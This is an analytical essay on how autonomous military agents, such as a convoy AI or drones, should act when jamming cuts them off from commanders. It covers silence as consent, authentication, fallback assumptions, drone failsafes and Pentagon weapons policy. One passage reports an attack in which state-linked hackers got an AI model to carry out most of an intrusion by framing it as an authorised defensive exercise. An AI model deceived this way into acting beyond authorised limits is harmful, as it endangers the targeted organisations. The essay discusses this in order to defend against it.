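Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, and whichever attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A sends a message proposing to attack at dawn, but won't attack without knowing that it arrived, so General B sends back an acknowledgement. B doesn't know whether it arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A wouldn't know whether that message had arrived.

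*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a short proof that no number of messages is enough to guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan guarantees one after a certain number of deliveries. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Because the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other general must attack even if the last message is lost. The plan would therefore work without that message. Repeating the argument removes every message, leaving a plan in which B attacks without having heard of it, which is impossible.

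The generals fail even if the messenger gets through every time, because they have to allow for the chance that he won't. They lack common knowledge, which means that both know about the attack, both know that the other knows, and so on without end. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) shows that two parties can reach it if they share a clock, timestamp their messages and have a guarantee that messages arrive within a fixed delay. If a message sent at 04:00 is certain to arrive within a minute, both sides know at 04:01 that it has arrived, and each knows that the other knows, but an enemy with a jammer can remove that certainty.

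The proof rules out certainty, but commanders regularly act without it. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) argues that it can be perfectly rational for the generals to attack after a few messages, and cites experiments in which many people make the equivalent choice. He thinks the models that imply otherwise are wrong to assume that the generals have common knowledge of each other's rationality.

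The convoy agent needs only to receive the commander's answer to choose a road. It doesn't need common knowledge, so it can act even if headquarters doesn't know the answer arrived. The lack of common knowledge becomes a problem when another unit's safety depends on the convoy's choice. Suppose the commander orders a company to leave its positions and guard the village road, and the company and the convoy would each be in danger without the other. If each message has a 90% chance of arriving, sending a confirmation three times gives a 99.9% chance that at least one arrives. But that assumes the losses are independent, and a jammer could block all three. If each transmission carries a 5% risk of a strike, sending three would also expose the convoy to a risk of about 14%.

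### When silence can count as consent

The Army's practice of reporting an intention and acting on it unless forbidden works only if both sides have agreed on what silence means. Otherwise a commander who disapproves of a convoy's plan might say nothing because he expects the convoy to wait for his permission.

*Silence* (Goren and Moses, 2018) describes what one party can infer from another's silence. If the sender is certain to send a message whenever a condition is false, and the message is certain to arrive by a known time, then receiving nothing by that time proves the condition true. If the sender or the link might fail, silence proves only that the condition is true or something has failed.

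For the convoy, this means the agent needs a receipt for its report, since a commander who has not seen the report cannot object to it. The commander also needs time to read it and a way to get an objection back. A receipt shows that messages could travel both ways when headquarters sent it, but the enemy might start jamming a minute later.

Suppose the agent reports that it will take the village road at 04:40 unless the commander objects, and it receives confirmation that the report arrived. There is a 0.6 probability that the village rule takes priority over the deadline, in which case he will object. If an objection has a 90% chance of getting through, silence raises the probability that the deadline takes priority to 0.87, from 0.40. If an objection has a 50% chance, the probability rises only to 0.57, where the two roads are equally good. If the enemy blocks every objection, it stays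 at 0.40. The agent would do better to propose the detour, because it would take that road anyway without further information.

A probability of 0.87 makes the village road a good bet, but the agent has no permission to take it unless the commander agreed beforehand to treat silence as consent. In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli similarly argues that a system should pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation does not come, instead of "continuing because no one said no." His argument would apply to entering the village but not to starting down the detour.

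Goren and Moses also show how silence can be conclusive even when some senders may fail. If at most one of two senders can fail, and both must report any objection, silence from both proves that there is none. A headquarters could try this with two relays on separate routes, but a jammer that covered both would defeat it.

### How an enemy can use silence

An enemy that knows how an agent reacts to silence can use jamming to control what it does. If the convoy halts until it gets an answer, an hour of jamming keeps it stopped on the road and makes it lose 18 points. If it always takes the detour after 20 minutes, the enemy can jam for 20 minutes and wait beside the detour.

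A limit on waiting at least restricts what the enemy gains from jamming alone. An agent that waits two periods and then takes the detour averages 58 points on a fully jammed link, compared with 88 if it gets a perfect answer immediately. To make an ambush harder, the staff could vary the length of the wait and, if the map shows other detours, approve more than one.

Jamming also gives armies a reason to build systems that need no link. War on the Rocks argues for autonomous drones and robots because of electronic warfare and a shortage of human operators. Such a system doesn't get stuck waiting for an answer, but the enemy can still use jamming to choose when the system must decide alone.

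Forged answers can do more damage than silence. A genuine answer gains the convoy 24 points on average. Suppose a forged one sends it down the village road into an ambush, leaving it 200 points worse off than the detour. If a fraction *f* of answers are forgeries and the agent obeys them all, its average gain per answer is

24 × (1 − *f*) − 200 × *f*

This becomes a loss when more than about 11% of answers are forged. The agent should therefore require authentication before obeying any message that sends it through the village. A message to take the detour needs less proof, because the agent would take the detour anyway if it heard nothing.

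Even an authenticated message may be an old one that the enemy recorded and replayed. The agent could detect this if each message included the time it was sent and a reference to the agent's question, both covered by the authentication.

An enemy can also deceive a language model without forging a message from its commander. Oktenli's June article describes a cyber attack, disclosed in November 2025, in which state-linked attackers got an AI model to carry out most of an intrusion against about thirty organisations by presenting it as an authorised defensive exercise. He argues that a mechanism outside the model should decide whether an action is authorised, because an enemy can't bypass that mechanism by manipulating what the model reads. In the convoy, ordinary software could check the commander's key and keep the trucks out of the village unless the check succeeds.

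### How much proof to demand

An agent that demands too much proof may reject true messages. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, arrived on the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944 with orders to fight a guerrilla war and never surrender. According to History Hit's *Hiroo Onoda*, his superiors promised to come back for him however long it took. Japan surrendered in August 1945, but Onoda stayed in the jungle until March 1974.

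In October 1945, other Japanese holdouts showed Hiroo Onoda a leaflet about the surrender, and he dismissed it as a fake. He also rejected a leaflet with a surrender order from General Yamashita because he thought it had too many errors to be real. In 1952, searchers dropped family letters and photographs. Explore the Archive's *Hiroo Onoda, the Japanese Soldier Who Surrendered Decades After WWII Ended* says his home town had changed so much since the war that a photograph of the family house made him suspicious. The Taipei Times (2014) reported that he read Japanese newspapers searchers had left for him but took them for propaganda, and that he later said he had blamed the appeals on a puppet government in Tokyo.

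If Onoda's account is true, his mistake was to believe in a trick so thorough that it would produce the same evidence as peace, so no number of leaflets could change his mind. If he had instead considered each item twice as likely in peace as in war, ten independent items would have multiplied the odds of peace by about a thousand. He could reasonably have counted several leaflets as one piece of evidence, since the same enemy could have printed them all, but years of newspapers would have been much harder to fake.

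Onoda named a proof he would accept. In February 1974 he told Norio Suzuki, a young Japanese traveller who had come alone to look for him, that he was waiting for orders from his commanding officer. Suzuki went home, and the government found the officer, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi. Taniguchi flew to Lubang and read out an order relieving Onoda of duty, and Onoda surrendered the next day. If Taniguchi had died, nobody could have met Onoda's condition. An agent's staff should decide before the mission what proof the agent will accept, and provide a second way to supply it in case an officer dies or a key is lost.

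The case is weaker evidence if Onoda was lying. HistoryNet reports his ignorance only as his claim, and the ghostwriter of his autobiography later wrote that Onoda knew the war had ended. Villagers alleged that he and his men killed up to thirty civilians. Even if he was sincere, the leaflets gave him enough reason to stop raiding farms while he waited for better proof. He could not have undone a surrender to a trick, but he could have resumed the raids later.

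### Restoring permissions when the link returns

In a second article for the Modern War Institute, published in August 2026, Oktenli applies a similar asymmetry to weapons. He argues that software should lose a permission immediately when the evidence for it fails, and regain it only after good evidence has lasted for some time. His example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area looking for a target. It loses its data link and reliable satellite navigation, and correctly gives up its permission to attack. Then the link returns briefly. If one good reading restores the permission, the enemy can choose when the weapon may fire by switching a jammer on and off.

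Depending on the mission, Oktenli would require lasting evidence, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator or some combination of these. He does not set one recovery time for all systems, because a defensive weapon facing a mass attack may need its permissions back sooner than a munition flying near civilians. He wants testers to attack the recovery rule, for example with pulses of jamming. *From Emergence to Reversibility* supports the asymmetry, arguing that evidence too weak to justify restarting can still justify a narrow emergency stop.

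Oktenli offers no tests, but Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar rule in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*. Their software combined an agent's trust, stability and risk into one score and used it to assign the agent one of six levels of authority. If the score fell by more than 0.10 in one interval, the agent's level dropped at once to match it. The agent needed three good readings in a row to rise one level. They compared this rule with one that also required three readings to lower a level.

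In 100 simulated runs with a sudden failure, the asymmetric rule cut the agent's authority in the same interval as the failure, while the other rule took two intervals longer. When the researchers spread the same failure over 5 to 20 intervals, the asymmetric rule rarely detected it, because the score seldom fell far enough in a single step. The agent held too much authority for 16 to 19 of the 20 intervals on average, compared with about 10 under the other rule. An enemy could exploit this by increasing its jamming gradually. A rule that also compared the score with a fixed minimum would detect the slow decline.

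Permission can also go out of date while a message is on its way. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes numbering each version of an agent's authority. If a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and new evidence lowers its limit before the order goes out, the version becomes 42 and the software rejects the order. Shajari tested this only with simulated trades, but the convoy could use the same check. If the commander approves the village road at 04:10, but the lead truck detects signs of fresh digging there before the message arrives at 04:35, the approval should not stand.

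One objection to withdrawing permissions is that an enemy who knows about the rule will jam continuously to create a safe area. Oktenli replies that the enemy is already jamming, and that leaving a weapon its full permissions "simply converts uncertainty into permission." He wants designers to decide beforehand what a weapon may still do when its evidence is poor. It might lose permission to attack but continue to navigate, follow a target, relay data or return to a set area. It might still be allowed to attack some kinds of target if several of its own sensors agree.

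His reply only partly solves the problem. A unit covered by a jammer is still safer if the munition overhead can only watch, and the commander has to decide whether that is better than risking an attack on the wrong target. The convoy has less to lose. If jamming withdraws its permission to enter the village but still lets it take the detour, the enemy can delay the ammunition but cannot use the jammer to keep the trucks on the road.

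## Assumptions authorised before the link is lost

If a convoy whose communications are jammed may take the detour but not enter the village, someone has to decide that before it leaves. The commander can do so by authorising a fallback assumption, an answer to a possible gap in the orders that the agent may use if it cannot reach the commander. For the convoy, it could be as short as "If the direct road is blocked, staying out of the village takes priority over meeting the deadline."

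Commanders issue other instructions in advance too, and a fallback assumption is easy to confuse with them:

| Instruction | What it gives the agent | When it applies | Example for the convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback assumption | An answer to one gap | When the gap has appeared and the commander is out of reach | If the direct road is blocked, put the village rule first |
| Commander's intent | The purpose and desired end state | Throughout the operation | Keep the battalion supplied so that it can hold the ridge |
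| Standing order | A routine for every mission | Until someone changes it | Keep 50 metres between trucks |
| Rule of engagement | Limits on the use of force | Whenever the agent might use force | Do not fire on anyone who has not attacked the convoy |
| Lost-link procedure | A movement to carry out | When the link fails | Halt after ten minutes without contact |

A fallback assumption is one the commander authorises before the link is lost, for the agent to use if its orders lack something it needs. A lost-link procedure, by contrast, begins when the radio fails, even if nothing is missing from the orders. A convoy on an open road can lose its link for hours and need no assumption. The commander's intent is always in force, but the agent has to work out for itself what that intent implies about, for example, a choice between two roads. With a fallback assumption, the commander has already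 worked that out. A fallback assumption cannot loosen a rule of engagement, because limits on force come from policy and law as well as from the commander.

### Writing one for the convoy

A usable fallback assumption needs more than the answer itself. The convoy's might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gap | The orders do not rank the 06:00 deadline and the village rule |
| Trigger | The direct road is impassable, and either the orders forbid transmitting or headquarters has not acknowledged a call within five minutes |
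| Assumption | The village rule comes first |
| Permitted acts | Take the detour and arrive as late as 09:00, staying at least 500 metres from the village |
| Expiry | 09:00, or any new order that changes the deadline or the village rule |
| Report | The time and place of the blockage, the assumption used and the new arrival time, sent as soon as the link and the orders allow |

The assumption and the permitted acts need separate entries because an agent could draw several conclusions from the same assumption. If the village rule comes first, the agent could conclude that the convoy may unload at the roadside and go home, or that it may cut across farmland. In a collection from the Modern War Institute (2025), Jules Hurst argues that software for identifying objects should run unsupervised only if a mistake would do little harm compared with the benefit, the harm is reversible, or an operator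 can limit the risk. The detour easily passes this test because the trucks can turn round.

Under this fallback, the convoy does what it would have done without one. The fallback is still useful because the agent doesn't have to transmit a question or wait on the road for 40 minutes in case a reply comes, and the commander has already accepted the late delivery. If the commander had put the deadline first, the staff would need to write a narrower permission, such as one that ended if the lead truck detected fresh digging.

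### What drones do when the link fails

Drone makers and regulators have more experience with the simpler problem of keeping an aircraft safe when its pilot can no longer control it. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice from the US aviation regulator, required lost-link procedures to include at least a route, points to circle, altitudes, communications procedures and places to end the flight if recovery was not feasible. Air traffic controllers had to have each procedure available in its simplest form. The notice also introduced a transponder code, 7400, which an aircraft can transmit without its pilot to alert controllers that it has lost its link.

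PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for a widely used drone autopilot, shows how an operator sets a drone's response to a lost data link in advance. The operator chooses how long the link must be gone before the drone reacts, and whether it then holds its position, returns, lands, stops its motors or ends the flight. The operator can also turn the reaction off for certain flight modes, so the drone continues. For most failures, the drone first holds for a few seconds to give a person time to override it. If two failures call for different actions, the drone takes the more severe one, so landing takes priority over returning.

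A drone can't hold its position indefinitely. *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, from the drone maker DeltaQuad's manual, warns that if the operator has turned off the link-loss reaction and the link fails while the drone is paused, the drone stays where it is until the link returns or the battery runs low.

None of the three usual responses solves the convoy's problem. If it returns, the battalion gets no ammunition, and holding loses 3 points every ten minutes. It cannot continue along the direct road, and it needs to know which requirement comes first before it can take another.

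Two accidents with American Predator drones show why the trigger for a fallback needs care. In a 2016 crash, according to the U.S. Air Force, the aircraft was receiving commands again after losing its link, but its return link to the crew was down. The crew believed that the link was lost in both directions and that the aircraft was flying its preprogrammed emergency mission, which was not running. The aircraft instead obeyed a throttle setting that the crew had left at idle, and descended until it hit the ground.

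In 2017, another Predator lost its link at 13,000 feet. Radar controllers and a fighter aircraft could not detect it with certainty where it had lost the link or near its emergency route, and investigators had still not found the wreckage when the U.S. Air Force finished its report. Headquarters should be equally careful not to assume it knows where the convoy is. If it hears nothing, the trucks may be on the detour or still on the direct road with nothing in their way.

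### The value of asking before departure

The commander can settle the priority before the convoy leaves. The value of doing so is calculated as for a question on the road, but also includes the chance that the gap will appear. Suppose the direct road has a 0.2 chance of being blocked and the staff expect no link. If the road is blocked, an agent without an answer takes the detour and scores 64 on average, while an agent that knows the priority averages 88. Settling the priority beforehand is worth 0.2 × 24, or 4.8 points.

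A working link makes the early answer less valuable, because the agent could have asked later. With a 0.25 chance of an answer per ten-minute period and no cut-off, an agent that asks on the road averages 76. The early answer then adds only 12 points if the road is blocked, and 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 points before departure. In general:

Value of asking ahead = P(gap appears) × (score with the answer − score without it)

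| Link expected on the road | Average score without an early answer | Gain if the road is blocked | Value before departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 24 | 4.8 |
| 0.25 chance per period, waiting until 04:40 at the latest | 72.2 | 15.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 chance per period, no cut-off | 76 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Immediate answer, but 10 points lost by transmitting | 78 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Immediate and safe answer | 88 | 0 | 0 |

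The second and third rows leave out the danger of transmitting. If the 10-point loss were included, the agent in the second row would not ask, and the early answer would again be worth 4.8.

Asking at headquarters doesn't require breaking radio silence, and the early answer removes most of the reason to ask later. If there is a 5% chance that the commander's priority has changed since departure, checking it is worth only 3 points, while transmitting loses 10.

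A commander may have only a few minutes for such questions before a mission. Dividing each question's value by the minutes needed to answer it gives a reasonable order. These figures assume that there will be no link:

| Question | Chance it matters | Value of an answer if it does | Value before departure | Minutes to answer | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If a truck breaks down, should the convoy leave it? | 0.30 | 10 | 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 |
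| Does the deadline or the village rule come first? | 0.20 | 24 | 4.8 | 2 | 2.4 |
| If the receiving unit has moved, should the convoy follow it? | 0.05 | 60 | 3.0 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Which of two radio channels should the convoy use on arrival? | 0.90 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

A commander with three minutes should answer the first two questions, which together are worth 7.8 points. Starting with the highest-stakes question, about the receiving unit, would take all three minutes and gain 3 points. Starting with the question most likely to arise would use a minute on choosing a radio channel, which a signals officer could have done.

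The order of the questions depends on where each gap would appear. A question about loading the trucks can wait if they load within sight of headquarters, while one about the far end of the route may have to be settled in advance. Some questions can also fill several gaps at once. If the commander explains that the village is mined, the agent learns which requirement comes first and that it shouldn't send even a single truck through to save time. Asking why the convoy must avoid the village is therefore a better use of two minutes than asking only for the ranking.

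Someone has to think of these questions in advance. Software that compares routes with the orders could also help, if the staff closed each road on the map in turn. This check would have found the convoy's conflict before departure.

### Key tasks for a jammed drone

*Commander's Intent for Machines* (Corbett, 2025) proposes that drones continue useful parts of a mission when jamming cuts them off from their operators. Corbett, an intelligence officer who leads a research team at the Army Cyber Institute, wrote the article for the Modern War Institute. A commander's statement of intent normally includes key tasks, which a force must do to reach the desired end state. Under the proposal, AI software would translate these tasks into instructions a machine can follow, and operators would load them before launch. A drone that lost contact with its operator would fall back on these instructions.

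He illustrates this with a fictional reconnaissance mission. A ground unit has a ranked list of enemy systems to find and knows several areas where they may be. It launches small drones with cameras, but jamming soon cuts its link to them. Each drone then visits the areas in order, scanning its video for objects on the list. If satellite navigation fails as well, the drone works out its position from its movement sensors and a map it builds of its surroundings. When it recognises a target, it estimates the coordinates.

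The artillery cannot use the coordinates until someone receives them, so the drone flies back towards the place where it lost its link, and on towards its operator, until it can transmit. The operator then gives it the same tasks again or new ones. The drone never uses a weapon, although Corbett acknowledges that its report would probably lead other units to attack.

The convoy could also go back to report. If its last working link was on a ridge ten minutes behind it, it could leave at 04:00, ask from the ridge and return by 04:20, early enough for either route. Even if driving were as dangerous as standing still, the round trip would lose 6 points and the message another 10. An immediate and perfect answer would be worth 24 points, leaving a gain of 8. For Corbett's drone, the danger is that an enemy who watched it fly home could follow it towards the operator.

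Corbett calls his method commander's intent, but he chooses key tasks because they are the easiest part of the intent to turn into instructions. The drone carries something closer to a lost-link procedure with a mission inside it. This works as long as the tasks fit the situation. Suppose the drone finds the third target on its list in the first area it searches. It could fly back and report, which would give the artillery something to hit, or keep looking for the first target on the list, which is more important, while the third may drive away. The ranking of targets doesn't determine which it should do, so the operator would also need to supply a fallback assumption.

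The proposal had not been tested. Corbett wrote in July 2025 that the necessary technology existed but that no single military system combined it, and that little research had dealt with reading intent in a military context. Even so, Defense One's *The Army wants drones that understand ‘commander’s intent’* (2025) reported in October that a draft Army drone strategy had adopted the goal.

### Britain's letters of last resort

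Soon after taking office, each British prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, with orders for use if an attack has destroyed the government. Cabinet Office staff brief the prime minister on the options, but only the prime minister knows what the letter contains. Gower (2019), who commanded two submarines and later oversaw policy on British nuclear command and control, describes the arrangement in *United Kingdom*.

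A submarine on patrol can receive messages but almost never transmits, because it must stay hidden. Its commander cannot ask what the prime minister would want, and after an attack there might be nobody to ask.

According to Naval Gazing (2026), a naval history blog, the prime minister can order the submarine to retaliate, order it not to, tell it to find a friendly government and serve under it, or leave the choice to its commander. The government has never published the list of options. *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM’s nuke orders* (Pashby, 2026) reports that in August the Cabinet Office confirmed it held information about the options but withheld it on national security grounds.

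The prime minister writes the letters without knowing who will have attacked, why, or who will still be alive. They show that a person can settle a choice in advance under that much uncertainty, if the question is narrow enough. They also give the commander the prime minister's own decision, which official policy could not. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Trident on the Radio* (2008), the former Defence Secretary Denis Healey said he would have decided against retaliation if the decision had come to him. A submarine commander who tried to infer Healey's wishes from a policy of nuclear deterrence would probably have got them wrong.

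Much of the difficulty is in deciding when the commander may open the letter. Gower describes a long and exhaustive series of checks that the commander must complete first. In 1983, commanders of the earlier Polaris submarines could open a separate letter from the fleet's commander-in-chief if there had been an evident nuclear attack on Britain, or if all British naval communications had stopped for four hours. That letter set out the conditions for opening the prime minister's. Naval Gazing mentions the best-known sign reported since, the disappearance of BBC Radio 4's long-wave broadcast. An accident is much less likely to cut off several independent signals than one radio link, which is another reason for the convoy to listen for routine broadcasts.

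An authorisation is also useless without the means to act on it. Gower explains that because of the last-resort policy, British missiles have no permissive action links, locks that need a code from outside. Each submarine sails with everything it needs to launch. Similarly, if software kept a convoy out of the village until the commander's cryptographic key arrived, the staff would have to put an equivalent key on the trucks to permit the village road in advance, and the enemy might capture it.

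Letters can also go out of date. The old set stays in force until new letters reach the submarines, so a commander might open orders from a prime minister who has already left office, as Naval Gazing points out. Nobody learns from the letters afterwards. Pashby reports in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* that, according to the Ministry of Defence, the government does not keep letters once new ones replace them. Secrecy suits the letters' purpose, since an enemy has to allow for retaliation whatever the prime minister has written. A convoy's staff would do better to keep a record of every fallback assumption and compare it with what happened.

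The option to use one's own judgement gives a submarine commander permission to decide but no guidance on how, so it isn't really a fallback assumption. A prime minister might reasonably trust an officer with that decision after a long career, but a commander who gave the convoy agent the same instruction would leave it with the same problem it had at 04:00.

### Several agents out of contact

Agents that lose contact with one another can each make a sensible guess and still cause harm if their guesses conflict. Suppose an uncrewed escort is due to protect the convoy on its last stretch, and both learn that the direct road is blocked. The convoy's agent puts the village rule first and takes the detour. The escort's agent has seen a report that the battalion is short of ammunition, so it puts the deadline first and goes to the village road. The convoy then drives the detour unprotected.

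If each agent independently has a 0.6 chance of putting the village rule first, two agents have a 52% chance of agreeing (0.6² + 0.4²), and five have about a 9% chance of all agreeing. Installing the same model on all of them would help but might not be enough, since Pu and colleagues found omissions where the same agent's results varied from one run to the next.

A shared fallback assumption fixes this if every agent uses the same trigger as well as the same answer. The agents need not all take the same action. If three convoys put the village rule first and all turn onto a narrow detour at once, they will block it, so the staff should also decide which convoy goes first and which ones wait.

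A shared fallback also limits what the commander can safely change. If headquarters reaches the convoy but not the escort, an order to take the village road will send the trucks away from an escort that is still following the old plan. Leaving a slightly worse plan in place for both may be better than improving it for only one.

Civil aviation has had the same problem with lost-link procedures. Different manufacturers and operators used different procedures, which made drones harder for controllers to predict, according to George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a description of a project for the research organisation MITRE. The FAA glossary's definition of a lost link, in the 2023 wording quoted in PilotsCafe's *Lost Link (LL)*, states that the aircraft will perform "a predictable or planned maneuver." The standards body RTCA has also published common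 guidance modelled on what pilots do when their radios fail, according to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*.

The US military is less far along. In *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*, Yamada and Schaefer (2025) complain that each service has its own approach to autonomy, without shared definitions or a common messaging layer. Both acknowledge that they work for companies that sell autonomous systems and have an interest in the outcome. Shared definitions still matter for fallbacks, because an Army convoy and a Marine escort cannot share a trigger such as "link lost" if one defines it as ten seconds of silence and the other as ten minutes.

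Sharing fallbacks more widely means that an enemy who captures one truck could learn where every convoy will go when jammed. The staff can limit the damage by giving each agent only the fallbacks that it and its immediate partners need.

### What a list of fallbacks leaves out

No list of fallbacks covers every case. Ten things that might or might not go wrong on a journey can combine in 1,024 ways, and a commander who had to approve hundreds of fallbacks would probably start approving them by habit, as users of coding agents seem to do with permission requests. Even the fallbacks on a short list can conflict. If one sends the convoy home after an hour without contact and another sends it down a four-hour detour, both will apply at 05:00. PX4 can settle such a conflict by severity because its actions form a single scale, from a warning to ending the flight. Going home and arriving late have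 no built-in order of severity, so the staff would have to rank them.

A broader fallback, such as "If cut off, do whatever best serves the battalion," would apply to every gap on the journey, but it leaves the agent to make the judgement that the commander meant to keep. The staff could test for this by giving the wording to two officers, or by running the agent on it several times in simulation. If the officers choose different roads, or the agent's choice varies between runs, the wording leaves the decision to the agent.

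A narrow fallback can also become wrong after the commander approves it. Suppose the commander put the deadline first, and there is a 4% chance each hour that some event, such as the discovery of mines, reverses that priority. With the convoy's scores, the village road remains the better choice until the chance of a reversal passes 43%, which takes almost 14 hours. If taking the village road by mistake would score −200 instead of 0, the limit falls to about 18%, and the permission should expire after just under five hours. A fallback that sends the convoy down the detour can safely last much longer, almost 21 hours with the original scores. It therefore makes sense to set each permission's expiry by the harm it could do, rather than give the whole list one time limit.

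### Whether intent can cover the rest

Defenders of mission command reply that commanders state their intent because they have never been able to list everything. The Marine Corps Association's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* argues that simple orders and a simple intent help subordinates act faster when communications are poor, and uses Nelson at Trafalgar as an example. Before the battle in 1805, Nelson wrote to his captains that if they could not see or understand his signals, no captain could do very wrong by placing his ship alongside an enemy's.

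Nelson's sentence served a whole fleet, and it is very nearly a fallback assumption, with a trigger and a permitted act. His captains knew his plan, and closing with the enemy did not conflict with another rule he had left unexplained, whereas the convoy's difficulty comes from a conflict of that kind.

Suppose the commander adds the statement of intent from the first table, "Keep the battalion supplied so that it can hold the ridge." A good reader would probably conclude that the deadline matters most and choose the village road. If the village is mined, the battalion gets no supplies. Neither a more capable language model nor a human officer given only that statement would avoid this mistake by reading it more carefully, because it doesn't include the reason for the village rule. The commander can fix the statement by adding the reason.

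Even when the intent contains the answer, the agent may misread it. Let *r* be the probability that the agent reads the right priority from the intent, whichever priority that is. Following its reading then scores 16 + 72*r* on average, by the same arithmetic as for a commander who sometimes answers wrongly. At *r* = 0.9, the convoy scores only 7.2 points less than with an explicit fallback that is certain to be right. At *r* = 2/3, it does no better than if the agent ignored the intent and took the detour.

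None of the tests of language-model agents described earlier measured *r* for military orders. Huang and colleagues' agents followed ambiguous rules less than half the time. That rate isn't *r*, because their tasks came without a commander's statement of purpose and an agent can break a rule it has understood, but it is still a poor basis for assuming that *r* is 0.9. An agent also has to notice a gap before it consults the intent, and even the best model in Trinh and colleagues' tests failed to ask about more than a third of the gaps.

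A unit could measure *r* in the same exercises that test the agent's confidence, by adding conflicts like the blocked road to past orders. Until then, it could let the agent rely on its own reading for reversible acts, such as starting down the detour or driving back to the ridge for a link, but require an explicit fallback assumption before the trucks enter the village.

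## What policy and law allow when no operator can be reached

A commander can approve a fallback assumption for the village road, but cannot grant every permission. US policy limits what weapons may do without an operator, and the law of armed conflict limits what anyone may attack. Both still apply when communications fail, and they rule out settling some gaps by comparing points.

### The Pentagon's rule on lost communications

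The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version in 2023. It distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, from autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further help from an operator once activated.

Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), if communications were degraded or lost, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform was not to select and engage targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator." A drone that lost its link could finish attacking a tank its operator had chosen, but it could not choose another target and attack it.

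The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has no such sentence. Some related wording changed too:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses its link | It must not select and engage new targets | No separate rule |
| Limits within which a weapon must complete an engagement | Time | Time, area, and other environmental and operational constraints |
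| Weapon cannot keep to those limits | End the engagement or "seek" operator input before continuing | End the engagement or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
| Supervised defensive weapons that skip senior review | Those defending crewed sites and platforms | Also those defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels |

Dropping the sentence changed less than it seems to. In 2012, a weapon had to meet the rule to be approved through ordinary channels, but three senior officials could still approve one that didn't. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon avoids that senior review only if it has no mode meant to work autonomously. A drone built to choose its own targets after losing its link has such a mode, so senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding.

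The deletion matters more for a weapon that starts choosing targets by accident. The 2012 rule required designers to prevent this. The 2023 text relies on a general duty to minimise failures, which was also present in 2012, and lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. This duty is looser than a prohibition because minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives.

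The Pentagon does not seem to have explained the deletion publicly. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) reports that Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, said one aim of the revision was to clarify the language. The drafters may have thought the sentence redundant.

The new exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles could apply to a gun on the convoy's escort that shoots down attacking drones. The gun would not need senior review if an operator supervises it and it selects only objects, never people, as targets. By definition, the operators of a supervised weapon can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon fails. Since jamming counts as a cause of failure, a strict reader would conclude that the gun needs senior review unless it stops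 firing when it loses its link. A manufacturer could reply that the definition concerns the weapon's design and that jamming on one night doesn't change its category. The directive does not settle this, and it should, because the enemy is most likely to jam the link during an attack on the convoy.

### Stopping when there is nobody to ask

The rule about ending an engagement or getting operator input applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Under the 2012 wording, a designer could argue that a weapon complied by seeking input, even if nobody replied. The 2023 wording rules out that argument, because a weapon that cannot obtain input must end the engagement.

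However, losing the link does not trigger the rule. Suppose senior officials have approved an autonomous drone, and its commander allows it to attack tanks in one valley until 06:00. If jamming starts at 05:00 and a tank appears in the valley at 05:30, the drone may attack without contacting anyone. If the tank crosses into the next valley, the drone may not attack it, because nobody can reach the drone to extend the area.

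The rule is harder to apply when the limits are incomplete, for example if the commander hasn't specified whether a farm at the valley's mouth counts as part of the valley. The directive ties the limits to what commanders and operators intended, so a boundary they had in mind but never stated still counts, even though the drone can't detect that it has crossed it. The safest design would have the drone break off whenever it is unsure whether it is within a limit.

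Breaking off an engagement can also lead to deaths, for example if soldiers are counting on the strike. The directive allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review for urgent military need. The waiver removes a check on whether the design ends engagements properly, but the policy that it should do so still applies.

### Agents that weapons policy leaves out

The 2023 directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so it does not apply to the convoy's unarmed trucks, even if the agent drives them for hours out of contact. The agent's limits come from its orders, doctrine and the law of armed conflict.

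Directive 3000.09's cyber exclusion covers agents that could do serious damage, such as those planned under ECHOTRIBBLE. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Horowitz told reporters that other policies already govern cyber systems and the department saw no need to add them to this one. An agent inside an enemy network may be as cut off as a submarine, because any message home could reveal it. If it is ordered to disable a supply server and finds a hospital's records on the same machine, the directive does not instruct it to stop.

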